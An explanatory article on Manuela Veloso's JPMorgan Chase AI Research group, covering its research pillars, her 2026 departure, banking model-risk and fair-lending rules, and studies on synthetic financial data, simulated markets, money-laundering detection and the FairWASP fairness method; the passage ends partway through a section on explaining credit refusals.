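# Manuela Veloso at JPMorgan Chase AI Research: the research programme and her views on responsible AI in banking

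## How Veloso came to JPMorgan Chase and what she built there

Manuela Veloso is a computer scientist who became known at Carnegie Mellon University for her work on AI planning and teams of robots. In July 2018 she moved to JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, to found JPMorgan Chase AI Research, which she led until February 2026. The group's research subjects included financial crime, market behaviour, the safe sharing of confidential data, and the fairness of decisions that computer models make about people.

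Veloso took a master's degree in electrical engineering in Lisbon and came to the United States in 1984 for a doctorate, which she did at Carnegie Mellon. AI planning computes a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a stated goal. A program can produce such a plan without carrying it out, and Veloso explains in JPMorgan Chase's *Head of AI research sees a collaborative future* that she took up robotics only because she wanted to see the plans executed. In 1996 she co-founded RoboCup, a yearly competition in which autonomous robots play soccer. According to the biography that accompanied her talk in *AI for Intelligent Financial Services* (Veloso, 2020), her teams won the RoboCup world championship several times, and her CoBot service robots covered more than 1,000 kilometres of university corridors on their own.

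Veloso brought an idea from her work on the CoBots into banking. The robots kept getting stuck at closed doors and lift buttons, and she concluded that better arms or language software would never remove every such limit. So she had them ask passers-by for help, an arrangement she calls "symbiotic autonomy". She told JPMorgan Chase that she expected people, in turn, to ask AI for help all the time.

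By 2018 Veloso was head of Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. The bank told its staff on 3 May that it had hired her as its first head of AI research, according to CNN's *JPMorgan's latest hire proves the bank is serious about artificial intelligence* (2018). Carnegie Mellon described the move as a leave of absence from 1 July. She first reported to Sanoke Viswanathan, chief administrative officer of the corporate and investment bank, the division that serves companies and institutional investors. American Banker's *JPMorgan recruits top academic for AI efforts* says she was to work with the existing data analytics and quantitative research teams and seek partnerships with universities. So the bank already had plenty of people applying machine learning, and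 its technology budget that year was $10.8 billion. Viswanathan described Veloso's job as establishing a research capability.

She started alone. An undated Carnegie Mellon University biography describes a team of nearly 40 researchers with master's degrees or doctorates, and it had grown to 115 by 2024, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Meet the Speaker*. The fullest account of how she ran the group is Evident's *Why AI research really matters* (2026), an interview she gave two months after leaving. Evident, a firm that tracks AI use at 50 large banks, ranks hers as the largest AI research team among them, with nearly 40% of all the papers the 50 published during her time at JPMorgan.

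### Seven pillars and seven goals

Veloso told Evident that she spent her first few months as a "sponge", listening to the business and learning from it. She then settled on seven "pillars" of research and divided the team among them. Each group dealt with the business leaders whose work related to its research. The table lists the pillars as she named them in the interview, alongside the topics on J.P. Morgan's research page, with technical topics reworded in plainer language.

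| Pillar | Topics |
|---|---|
| Learning from Experience | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward); learning from data and from feedback |
| Data and Knowledge | Understanding data; learning from graphs, meaning networks of linked records; synthetic data, meaning artificial records; representing knowledge |
| Machine Vision and Language | No topics of its own: the multi-agent list appears here a second time, apparently by mistake |
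| Multi-Agent Systems | Simulation of many interacting actors; negotiation; game theory; mechanism design (choosing rules so that self-interested actors produce a wanted result) |
| Recourse, Optimization, and Planning | Describing a problem formally; optimisation; reasoning under uncertainty and time limits |
| Secure and Private AI | Privacy; cryptography; joint computation on data that each party keeps secret; federated learning (training one model without pooling the data) |
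| Safe Human-AI Interaction | Cooperation between people and AI ("agent symbiosis"); ethics and fairness; explainability; trust |

"Recourse" is probably an error in the transcript. The bank calls this pillar "Reasoning and Planning", and the topics under it fit that name better than the technical meaning of "recourse", which is the steps a refused applicant could take to get a different decision.

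The list reflects much of Veloso's earlier career. It has pillars on planning and on multi-agent systems, the field to which robot soccer belongs. The "symbiosis" of the CoBots reappears under human-AI interaction. The pillars on data and privacy owe less to robotics than to the bank, which holds many records that it is not free to share.

In April 2020 TWIML's *AI Research at JPMorgan Chase with Manuela Veloso* (2020), the notes to a podcast interview, gave part of a second list. It mentioned "seven lofty research goals" and named the first three: to eradicate financial crime, to liberate data safely and to perfect the client experience. "Liberating" data here means letting financial firms share information without leaking anything sensitive. J.P. Morgan's research page lists all three, along with four more: to predict and affect economic systems, to empower employees, to "agentize" compliance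 with policy (continuous, automatic checking of the bank's processes against laws and regulations), and to establish ethical and socially good AI. The page has no date, so the wording of those four may be later than 2020.

The goals describe what a bank would like to achieve, in terms a business manager can use when asking for a budget. Nobody could say when a goal such as eradicating financial crime had been reached. The pillars, by contrast, are branches of computer science in which a research group can hire people and write papers. A single goal draws on several pillars. For example, sharing data safely could use synthetic data, which belongs to Data and Knowledge, or cryptography, which belongs to Secure and Private AI.

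One pillar can also serve several goals. Sumitra Ganesh, who came to the group from the investment bank, led its work on multi-agent learning and simulation. Her team built a platform for agent-based simulation, in which many simulated actors, such as traders, react to one another. The platform's actors learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning. According to J.P. Morgan, the bank has used the platform to examine what would happen in markets, its own operational processes and consumer lending if conditions or strategies were different.

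### From a research result to a working system

According to Veloso, many projects began as requests from the business, and the researchers started others themselves where they saw an unsolved problem for AI in finance. Every solution had to go through rigorous testing and peer review. The team then adapted the published work to the business's needs and took it back to them. Veloso told Evident that deployment then required "champions" in both business and engineering who had the standing and the desire to change how a department worked.

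This order exposed a method to outside criticism before the group tried to persuade a manager to adopt it. Peer review is a limited filter, though. Reviewers judge whether an idea is new and whether the reported experiments support it, but they do not see the bank's systems and, for much of this work, could not see its data either. Veloso also speaks of "many dead ends", without saying how many projects ended that way or how many reached daily use. Evident's editors write that much of the research contributed to the bank's biggest AI successes, but they give no examples in the interview, so the claim is hard to assess.

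### The departure and the move towards the business lines

Veloso announced on LinkedIn on 19 February 2026 that she was stepping down. Risk.net, a trade publication, reported the news in its *People* column without naming a successor, and said it was unclear whether she planned to return to academia. The bank declined to comment to Risk.net. Her leave from Carnegie Mellon had become permanent by then, since J.P. Morgan's official biography of her, published while she still held the post, describes her as professor emerita.

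She left during a reorganisation. A week earlier the bank had made Guy Halamish chief operating officer of its commercial and investment bank and told him to "maximize the impact of AI" there, according to an internal memo reported in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Promotes Halamish With Mandate to Accelerate AI Rollout* (2026). Markets, payments, global banking and securities services would each have a chief data and analytics officer reporting to both Halamish and the head of that business. On the day of Veloso's post, Mousavizadeh and Ayles wrote in *AI remakes the org chart* (2026) that the research division would move into the business lines and that the bank was giving "blue sky" work a lower priority. Neither they nor Risk.net say that the reorganisation caused her departure.

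The group began under an executive of the investment bank. In June 2023, CIO Dive reported, the bank moved it into a new firm-wide data and analytics organisation under Teresa Heitsenrether, who had a seat on the bank's operating committee. Dispersing research among the business lines partly reverses that move. The central organisation has since lost some rank as well. According to Quartz (2026), Heitsenrether is retiring at the end of 2026, and her title and duties will pass to the chief technology officer, Scot Baldry, who will report to the chief information officer and will not join the committee.

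The reshuffle reflects a disagreement about where a bank's advantage in AI comes from. Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, expects very powerful models to arrive from outside whatever the bank does. In a podcast quoted by Mousavizadeh and Ayles, he argues that even the most advanced system creates no value until someone connects it to the firm's own data, tools and processes, so the bank should concentrate on that work. Veloso replies, in effect, that competitors can buy the same models and that only research produces the breakthroughs that set a firm apart. She continued to argue for open-ended enquiry after leaving the bank, in Risk.net's *Manuela Veloso on how banks can make their AI dreams reality*.

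Veloso told Evident that some banks could do well enough without a group like hers, by bringing in doctoral students for the summer and giving them the hardest problems. That brings her view much closer to Waldron's, but they still disagree about whether a bank that already has a hundred researchers should keep them together.

### The rules a bank works under

A bank cannot use a model simply because it performs well, wherever the researchers work. Three bodies of American rules are particularly relevant to the research.

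Model risk management is the testing, independent review and monitoring that bank supervisors expect for models in use. Throughout Veloso's time at the bank, the guidance in force was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter. The three federal banking agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026, two months after she left, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter also replaced a 2021 statement on models banks use to combat money laundering. The agencies expect the new letter to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

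The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the letter, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. A bank should decide how closely to examine a model based on its purpose, how much depends on its output, and the risks in the model itself, which grow with its complexity. Reviewers normally validate a model before its first use by examining its design and the evidence behind it, and by comparing its outputs with what happened. Monitoring continues afterwards because markets and customers change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate directly, the agencies accept that measures of interpretability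 or comparison with other models may be more practical, so research on explaining models is clearly useful here.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor control of models. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by taking actions itself. A bank therefore has to work out suitable controls for an AI agent that investigates transactions for fraud, even though the guidance covers a machine-learning model that scores the same transactions. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds. The request was still only planned on 9 July 2026, when the consultancy CRA discussed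 it in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

Fair-lending law, by contrast, is binding. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, religion, marital status or age. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards is not specific enough. A lender therefore has a legal problem if it cannot trace its model's refusals to particular reasons, even if the model is accurate.

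The Bank Secrecy Act also requires banks to give explanations, but to the government. When a bank suspects money laundering or certain other crimes, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, explaining what happened and why it looks suspicious. An alert from a detection model only starts that process, because someone still has to establish the reasons. The law also makes the reports confidential and forbids the bank from telling customers that it has reported them. The most useful records for training a model on suspected laundering are therefore among the hardest for a bank to share with outside researchers.

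## Experiments on artificial data: customer records, markets and money laundering

Confidential reports of suspected crime are only a small part of the data a bank may not share freely. Credit-reporting law, contracts with data vendors and customers' privacy choices also limit who can see a record, even among the bank's own departments. Veloso's group therefore worked on synthetic data, which a bank makes either by transforming real data or by simulating the process that produces them.

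*Six Levels of Privacy* (Balch, Potluru and colleagues, 2024), which Veloso co-wrote, describes how a bank can use such records. The bank can share them at less risk than real ones, add them to real data to fill gaps when training a model, and use them for testing. Engineers checking a fraud detector, for instance, can plant fraudulent patterns in the data and see whether the detector flags them.

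These uses have conflicting requirements. The more closely artificial records resemble the real ones, the more an outsider can infer about real customers. Blurring the records to protect those customers may make them unfit for their purpose. Balch and colleagues conclude that a dataset can seldom score well on realism, privacy and utility at once. Users do not always need realism, though. A payment system that handles every transaction in the bank's history may still fail on a negative amount that nobody has yet entered.

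### Six levels of privacy

The paper ranks methods of making synthetic data by how well they withstand attack. In a reconstruction attack, someone who knows part of a person's record, perhaps from a voter register, finds the matching entry and learns the rest. A membership inference attack reveals only that a person was in the original data, which is still damaging if the data covers, say, customers in default. Property inference reveals facts about the whole dataset, such as the average salary of a bank's clients, and mainly threatens the bank's commercial secrets.

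| Level | How the bank makes the data | Protection and remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removes or masks names and other identifying details | Loses no usefulness, but reconstruction remains possible |
| 2 | Also adds noise to other fields, or swaps values between records | Can guarantee protection against membership inference, at some cost in usefulness |
| 3 | Fits a generative model to the real data and draws new records from it | No record is a copy, but attacks can still succeed, especially if the output is much larger than the original |
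| 4 | Does the same, then runs known attacks on each dataset | Resists the attacks tried, to a standard the business sets |
| 5 | Simulates the process by rules, tuned to match real statistics | Protects individuals well, but property inference remains possible |
| 6 | Simulates the process without tuning it to real statistics | Blocks property inference too, but may be unrealistic |

The guarantee at Level 2 comes from differential privacy, a method of adding random noise. Potluru, Borrajo and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Applications in Finance*, a longer overview that Veloso also co-wrote, give the definition. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. In the strictest version, a procedure M is differentially private if, for every set C of possible outputs,

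P(M(D) ∈ C) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ C).

If ε is 0.1, including one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an attacker can learn very little from the output about whether that record was included.

Level 3 has no such guarantee unless the bank builds differential privacy into the generator. Balch and colleagues give the example of a bank that draws a million artificial records from a model built from only 1,000 real ones. The artificial records would tend to cluster around the real ones, with an average of 1,000 for each, and an attacker could use the clusters to work out where the real records lie.

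Level 4 is meant to catch this kind of leak by testing, but the paper lets each business choose the tests and the pass mark. That is understandable, since a leak that matters in one dataset may be harmless in another, but it means that two datasets with the same label can differ greatly in safety, and that the department that wants the data may have a say in what counts as safe. Passing the tests also doesn't show that a dataset is safe from attacks nobody has published yet. Differential privacy does cover those attacks, so a Level 2 dataset with a small ε may protect individuals better than a Level 4 dataset without it, and the levels are better read as a list of methods than as a ranking of safety.

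Potluru and colleagues recommend Levels 1 and 2 for sharing, 3 and 4 for improving AI models, and 5 and 6 for testing software. They also describe how the group simulated millions of trades at Level 5 for engineers at the bank, who wanted to know whether an application could handle another sudden surge in trading like those caused by events such as Brexit and the outbreak of Covid-19. Potluru and colleagues call this a streamlined form of stress testing that had not existed before, but they give no results.

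Researchers at Capital One, another large American bank, have since proposed strengthening Level 5 by adding differential-privacy noise to the statistics that tune the simulation (Ibikunle, Farnan and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupling Identity from Utility*). Everything the simulation produces would then carry the privacy guarantee, however long it ran. They are concerned that errors may accumulate. One simulator of mobile payments that they discuss runs for 720 steps, each starting from the balances the last one left, so a small error in the settings could grow until the artificial economy drifts into something like hyperinflation.

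### Simulated markets

Banks usually test a trading strategy by replaying past market data. If the strategy places a large order to buy shares in a real market, the order uses up the cheapest offers, the price rises, and other traders respond. In a replay, the recorded orders arrive unchanged, because the traders who placed them never saw the new order. A live experiment cannot isolate the order's effect either, because nobody can observe the same market both with and without the order.

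A simulation of many interacting traders allows that comparison. The group relied on ABIDES, an open-source simulator that David Byrd and Tucker Balch of Georgia Tech built with Maria Hybinette of the University of Georgia, with support from the National Science Foundation. Balch then joined JPMorgan. In ABIDES, simulated traders send messages to a simulated exchange, which keeps a limit order book, the running list of unfilled offers to buy and sell at stated prices (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, *ABIDES*, 2019). Each trader draws on its own stream of random numbers, so a researcher can run the same day twice, with and without one order, and attribute every difference to that order.

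*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019), which Veloso did not co-write, compared this approach with replay. When the researchers placed large orders in a replay of one morning's real trading, the price jumped, then moved back towards its recorded path. In a simulation with 100 very simple traders, the price settled at a new level instead, which agrees better with existing models of how large orders move prices. The researchers did not call either method more realistic, because no one can observe how the real market would have responded.

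Much depends on whether the simulated traders behave plausibly. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, including Veloso, 2019) lists "stylized facts", statistical patterns that recur across real markets, and checks ABIDES against some of them. The simulations used two populations of traders. One had 100 "zero-intelligence" traders, who ignore the order book and trade on a noisy estimate of the share's value. The other mixed 50 of these with traders who follow price trends, learn from recent orders or stand ready to both buy and sell.

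Both populations produced extreme price changes more often than a bell curve would, as real markets do, and the mixed one came closer to the historical data. In real markets one price change is almost no help in predicting the next, and neither simulation reproduced this properly. Real trading is also heaviest at the opening and the close, but the mixed population traded least at those times. Vyetrenko and colleagues concluded that traders who learn from one another might be necessary. Two years later *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021), also co-written by Veloso, adapted ABIDES for reinforcement learning so that researchers could train agents inside the simulated market.

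Public data does not show who placed which order, so nobody can check hand-written traders against real ones. Coletta, Moulin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data*, replaced these traders with a single "World Agent" that stands for everyone else in the market. The paper is the group's work, but Veloso is not an author. The model takes in the recent state of the order book and generates the next order. In the more flexible of two versions, a generator network proposes orders and a second network, the critic, scores how real they look. During training, the generator also had to continue from market states it had produced itself, which penalised small errors that would otherwise build up.

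Coletta and colleagues trained the World Agent on three or four days of Nasdaq data for each of four stocks and tested it on nine other days. It matched the distribution of price changes better than a hand-written population did. They then added a trader who bought heavily for half an hour. When this trader's target was 10% of the usual volume, the average price rose by about 0.5% and later returned to normal. At 50%, it rose by more than 1% and stayed up. The model did less well at reproducing how far from the best price traders place their orders. All four stocks were "small-tick", meaning the minimum price step is small relative to the price, and the paper leaves large-tick stocks to future work.

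A good match with known statistics shows that the simulated market looks realistic when nobody disturbs it. But a bank wants the simulator to predict how the market would react to the bank's own trades, and two models that match every listed pattern can still react differently to the same large order. The price-impact test addresses this only in part, by showing that the reaction has the expected shape. The 0.5% figure cannot be checked because there is no record of how the real market would have reacted. Three or four days of training data are also unlikely to include a crisis, when the answer would matter most.

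More data has helped simulated markets match the statistics of real ones. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026), including Borrajo and Veloso, trained a 524-million-parameter model on order records from more than 9,000 American stocks. For price changes over ten-second intervals, the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions averaged 0.013, compared with 0.039 for an older statistical model in which each order makes further orders more likely. The older model was still closer to real data on the spread between the best buying and selling prices and, by the same measure, on the volume of buy orders. The researchers suggest using their model for stress testing and for training trading agents, but say they have not yet validated it for these uses.

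Other researchers have also turned to models that learn from data. *FlowLOB* (2026) describes platforms such as ABIDES as easy to interpret and steer but reproducing only some of the known patterns. *M3* (2026) generates individual orders and applies its model to market stress and the effect of large orders. The method in *Painting the market* (2025) achieved the best results on LOB-Bench, a standard test for artificial order books, but still had difficulty with large-tick stocks.

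### Catching simulated money launderers

Money laundering moves criminal proceeds through the financial system to hide their origin. It consists largely of transactions that would be innocent if someone else made them, and launderers change their methods once banks learn to spot them. In *Simulating and Classifying Behavior in Adversarial Environments Based on Action-State Traces*, Borrajo, Veloso and Shah (2020) therefore started their simulation from each customer's goals, whereas a market simulator can treat traders as a group. They simulated customers by AI planning, using a standard language for planning problems that Veloso had helped to define in 1998.

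Each simulated customer acquires goals over time. An honest customer may want a job or a house, or need to pay a utility bill. A criminal has such goals too, but also aims to commit crimes and launder the proceeds. A planner computes actions to achieve the current goals, and the simulator carries them out, calling the planner again when a new goal appears or something unexpected happens. Laundering begins with placement, which brings the money into the financial system through cash deposits or digital money. Layering then moves it between accounts to obscure the trail, and integration puts it to ordinary use, for example by paying bills.

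A filter then removes whatever a bank could not see. For example, the bank sees a withdrawal but not that the cash is criminal. The remaining data form a "trace", in which actions alternate with states, such as who owns an account and what it holds.

The classifier, CABBOT, compares a new trace with traces whose type it already knows and gives it the label of the nearest one. An investigator can look up that nearest case and see which actions and states matched, which is useful to a bank that must explain its suspicions to the authorities. The simplest of four distance measures looks only at the sets of action names, A and B, in the two traces:

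d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If one customer opens an account, deposits cash and transfers money, and another opens an account, deposits cash and pays a bill, they share two of the four kinds of action, so the distance between them is 0.5. The most elaborate measure also compares the people and accounts involved and the changes each action caused.

Borrajo and colleagues trained CABBOT on ten traces of each type and tested it on 20 new ones. They tried each of the four distance measures under six assumptions about what the bank can see. CABBOT labelled every trace correctly in 20 of the 24 combinations. Its lowest accuracy was 65%, with the simplest measure and a bank that could not see company records, cash withdrawals or digital money.

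They had introduced that restricted view because they found a flaw in their simulation. The criminals founded companies, withdrew cash and used digital money, while the honest customers did none of these things. CABBOT could therefore tell the groups apart by habits the programmers had given them unintentionally. In a later experiment, honest customers could also found companies. CABBOT's accuracy then ranged from 80% to 100%, depending on how much the bank could see and the length of the trace, and stayed at 100% when the bank could use everything it would normally see. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, scored between 55% and 95%. The difference in founding companies therefore does not fully explain CABBOT's accuracy. But they report no similar correction for withdrawals or digital money, so some of the unintended advantage may remain.

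The most interesting test used a laundering method that was not in CABBOT's training data. Borrajo and colleagues trained it on criminals who deposited cash and tested it on criminals who used digital money. It again labelled all 20 traces correctly, but needed 8.3 observations on average to reach its final answer, compared with 2.75 when the training had included both methods. The decision tree also eventually labelled every trace correctly, after about 51 observations. CABBOT's result is encouraging, but only the placement stage was new. The same program had generated the rest of the criminals' behaviour, whereas a real launderer could change the other stages too.

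Twenty test traces are also very few. A classifier with a true accuracy of 83% would get all 20 right about once in 40 attempts, so the two-sided 95% interval for a perfect score runs from about 83% to 100%. For the 65% result, it runs from roughly 41% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing. Inactive customers are even harder to classify, and CABBOT's accuracy was between 40% and 65% when a new goal arose in only one step out of a hundred.

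Even a much larger test of this design would not reflect how rare launderers are. The test drew on both types of customer at random, while in a real bank nearly everyone is honest. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 customers laundered money, a detector that caught 95% of launderers and wrongly flagged 5% of honest customers would raise 95 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so about 2% of its alerts would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, which is too low for a test with 20 traces to measure.

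These figures are illustrative, but the problem is familiar from card fraud. Potluru and colleagues use a public dataset in which 492 of 284,807 transactions, or 0.172%, are fraudulent, and they raised that share to a third before working with the data. *FINESSE* (Farnan, Eng and colleagues, 2026) shows on simulated card customers how much the choice of score matters. Its two fraud detectors would rank a random fraudulent transaction above a random legitimate one about 76% of the time, but both scored only 0.04 out of 1 on a measure that reflects how many alerts are correct.

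### Planning office work

The group also used planning to carry out tasks for employees. In *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution*, Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues (2025), including Veloso, built a system that accepts requests in ordinary English, such as a request to chart yearly balances from a file and put the chart on a slide. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns the request into a list of objects, a starting state and goals. A conventional planner then computes the steps, each of which corresponds to a piece of code that people have written in advance. The system checks whether each step worked and makes a new plan if it did not.

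The work is divided this way because a language model can produce a plausible plan that does not work, whereas the planner guarantees that its plan reaches the stated goals. In one example, the system can read from either of two databases. The first costs 1 to read and 5 to query, and the second costs 2 for each, so the second has the lower total, 4 rather than 6, despite its higher reading cost. The planner found the better choice, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did not, and o3-mini did not find it consistently without hints. Both models are now far behind the best available, so the comparison is weak evidence about what current models need.

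The guarantee also applies only after the language model has translated the request. In the same example, the user gives the cost of reading the second database as 3, but the formal version has 2. The best plan happens to be the same either way, but the planner cannot detect such a discrepancy. Borrajo and colleagues demonstrate the system on a few worked examples and do not measure how often it understands a request correctly.

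## Theory and tests on decisions about people: fairness and explanation

Unlike a trading agent in a simulated market, a model that helps decide who gets a loan affects real applicants. The lender has to ask whether the model disadvantages some groups and whether anyone can explain its refusals. Veloso's group worked on both problems. She co-wrote the paper on FairWASP, the fairness method described here, but not the two papers on explanation.

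### FairWASP: changing how much past cases count

A lender can try to correct an unfair model by changing the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. In *FairWASP*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) change the data, because several teams may train different models on one dataset. Many older methods edit the records, for example by turning a past refusal into an approval. Xiong and colleagues warn that such edits may be unethical or even illegal in finance and healthcare. FairWASP leaves the records unedited and changes only how much each one counts in training.

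The aim is demographic parity, a fairness criterion under which each group receives a favourable decision at the same rate. FairWASP allows a tolerance, ε. If p is the rate of an outcome within one group after reweighting, and q is its rate in the whole original dataset, the weights must satisfy

max(p/q − 1, q/p − 1) ≤ ε

for every group and every outcome, refusals included.

Many sets of weights would do this, so FairWASP searches for the set that changes the data least, as measured by Wasserstein distance. If each record is a small pile of sand, with similar applicants close together, this distance is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by the distance it moves. Replacing an applicant with a very similar one therefore takes little work. When two datasets are close in this sense, models trained on them should perform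 similarly.

Suppose a lender approved 30 of 50 applicants in group A and 20 of 50 in group B, an overall rate of 50%. With ε = 0.1, each group's approval and refusal rates must lie between 45.5% and 55%. If the groups keep their sizes, A can have at most 27 approvals and B needs at least 23. FairWASP could drop three approved applicants from A and count three refused ones twice, then drop three refused applicants from B and count three approved ones twice. But it keeps only the total number of rows constant, so it could also drop six approved applicants from A and duplicate six approved ones in B, if that changed the data less. A would then have 24 approvals out of 44, and B 26 out of 56.

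These changes all use whole rows. Fractional weights such as 0.7 or 1.3 are also possible, but not every training program accepts them. Xiong and colleagues prove that whole-number weights are just as good, under one assumption. Each original row has one unit of weight to send to some row, possibly itself. The method adds a penalty for breaking the fairness limits, so a more distant row can be a better destination than a nearer one. Each row sends its whole unit to the destination with the lowest total of distance and penalty. A row that receives nothing disappears from the dataset, and a row that receives two units appears twice.

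The assumption is that no row has two equally good destinations. Xiong and colleagues expect this to hold almost always, but it fails in the example. With group sizes fixed, fractional weights could reduce approvals in group A to about 27.3, while using whole rows means reducing them to 27, which moves the data slightly further. In a dataset of thousands of rows, the difference would affect only a few.

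A variant, FairWASP-PW, compares the groups with each other instead of with the original overall rate. In the example, 27 and 23 approvals are both within the 10% tolerance, but 27 is 17% more than 23. The variant tries different common rates and keeps each group's rate within √(1 + ε) − 1 of the one being tried. For ε = 0.1 this is about 4.9%, which keeps the groups within 10% of each other.

### Results on public data

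Xiong and colleagues first tested FairWASP's speed on artificial data. Two commercial optimisation programs could not finish within an hour when the data had more than 10,000 rows. FairWASP solved every problem within five seconds, though less precisely. They then used four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Groups compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | About 49,000 people | Men and women | Salary above $50,000 |
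| Drug | 1,885 people | Men and women | Never used cannabis |
| Communities and Crime | About 2,000 communities | Share of Black residents above or below the median | Violent crime above average |
| German Credit | 1,000 credit decisions | Men and women | Credit approved |

Xiong and colleagues trained a small neural network on ten random splits of each dataset. They compared FairWASP with the unaltered data and with four earlier methods (one of them run only on Adult). One of the four also reweights records, and the other three transform them. The researchers plotted the gap between the groups' average results against the model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. FairWASP and its variant usually gave one of the best combinations of a small gap and accurate ranking, and both greatly narrowed the gap compared with the unaltered data. Xiong and colleagues describe the two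 methods' performance as "competitive" with the earlier ones, which is suitably modest because the results are shown only as plots.

On the German Credit dataset, the network sometimes predicted the same outcome for everyone. Such a model satisfies demographic parity perfectly but is useless, so a small parity gap means little unless the model also predicts well.

German Credit is also the only lending dataset of the four, and it comes from a single regional bank in Germany. It cannot show how FairWASP would affect applicants at a large American bank, or whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, so a bank would often have to estimate the group membership that these datasets include.

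### Is equal approval the right target?

Demographic parity is one of several fairness criteria, and these are sometimes incompatible, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Another criterion is that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. Suppose 30 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay, and a perfect model approves exactly those 50. The model meets this criterion but fails demographic parity. To approve 25 in each group, the lender would have to refuse five people in A who would repay and accept five in B who would not.

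The argument changes if the 30 and 20 are past approvals, as in German Credit, because the gap may then reflect earlier discrimination. Demographic parity is easier to defend when the lender has reason to distrust those past decisions. A lender cannot use FairWASP to determine which situation applies.

Equal rates in the training data also do not guarantee equal rates in later decisions. Take two groups of 50, each with 25 approvals after reweighting:

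| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 21 of 30 approved | 16 of 20 approved | 74% |
| Low income | 4 of 20 approved | 9 of 30 approved | 26% |

A model that uses only income, and approves anyone whose chance is above 50%, will approve everyone with a high income and nobody else. It approves 30 people in group A and 20 in group B, so the original gap returns in full. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues measured the gap in the trained models' results, but they leave to future work a theory of how well parity carries over.

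### May a lender use group membership?

Xiong and colleagues point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits the use of protected features such as sex in credit decisions. They therefore also tested models that did not receive a person's protected group as an input. But FairWASP needs the group to decide which past cases to drop or duplicate when preparing the training data, so leaving it out of the model's inputs does not settle whether the method is lawful.

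Until recently, federal law gave lenders a strong reason to look for fairer models. From 1977, Regulation B recognised disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group more than others, unless it served a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably serve as well. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups might have qualified as a less harmful means.

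The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed this with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

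Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The new official commentary still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics, if they were designed with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, quotes this commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A refused applicant could argue that reweighting by group fits this description. The lender could answer that it was correcting a distortion in its records and favouring nobody. The rule therefore weakens the legal reason to use a method like FairWASP but leaves the legal risk in place.

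The rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the other suit on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced the second suit for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

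Disparate impact also still applies under other laws. The Supreme Court recognised it in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some states apply it to other credit. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to block New Jersey's new rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

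A less intrusive approach is possible because many different models often predict almost equally well. Vidal and Ferry suggest choosing one that has other good qualities, such as fairness. A lender could train several models on the unaltered data and pick the one with the smallest gap. The lender would still need group data to measure the gap, but would not weight past applicants differently because of their group.

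### Explaining a refusal by comparison with similar applicants

NCLC notes that the 2026 rule left the duty to give reasons for refusing credit unchanged. SHAP is a common way to find those reasons. It divides a model's score among the applicant's features, such as income and debt, using the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value shares a team's winnings according to what each player adds, averaged over every order in which the players could join. SHAP measures what a feature adds by comparing the score using the applicant's own value with the average score using values from a comparison group.

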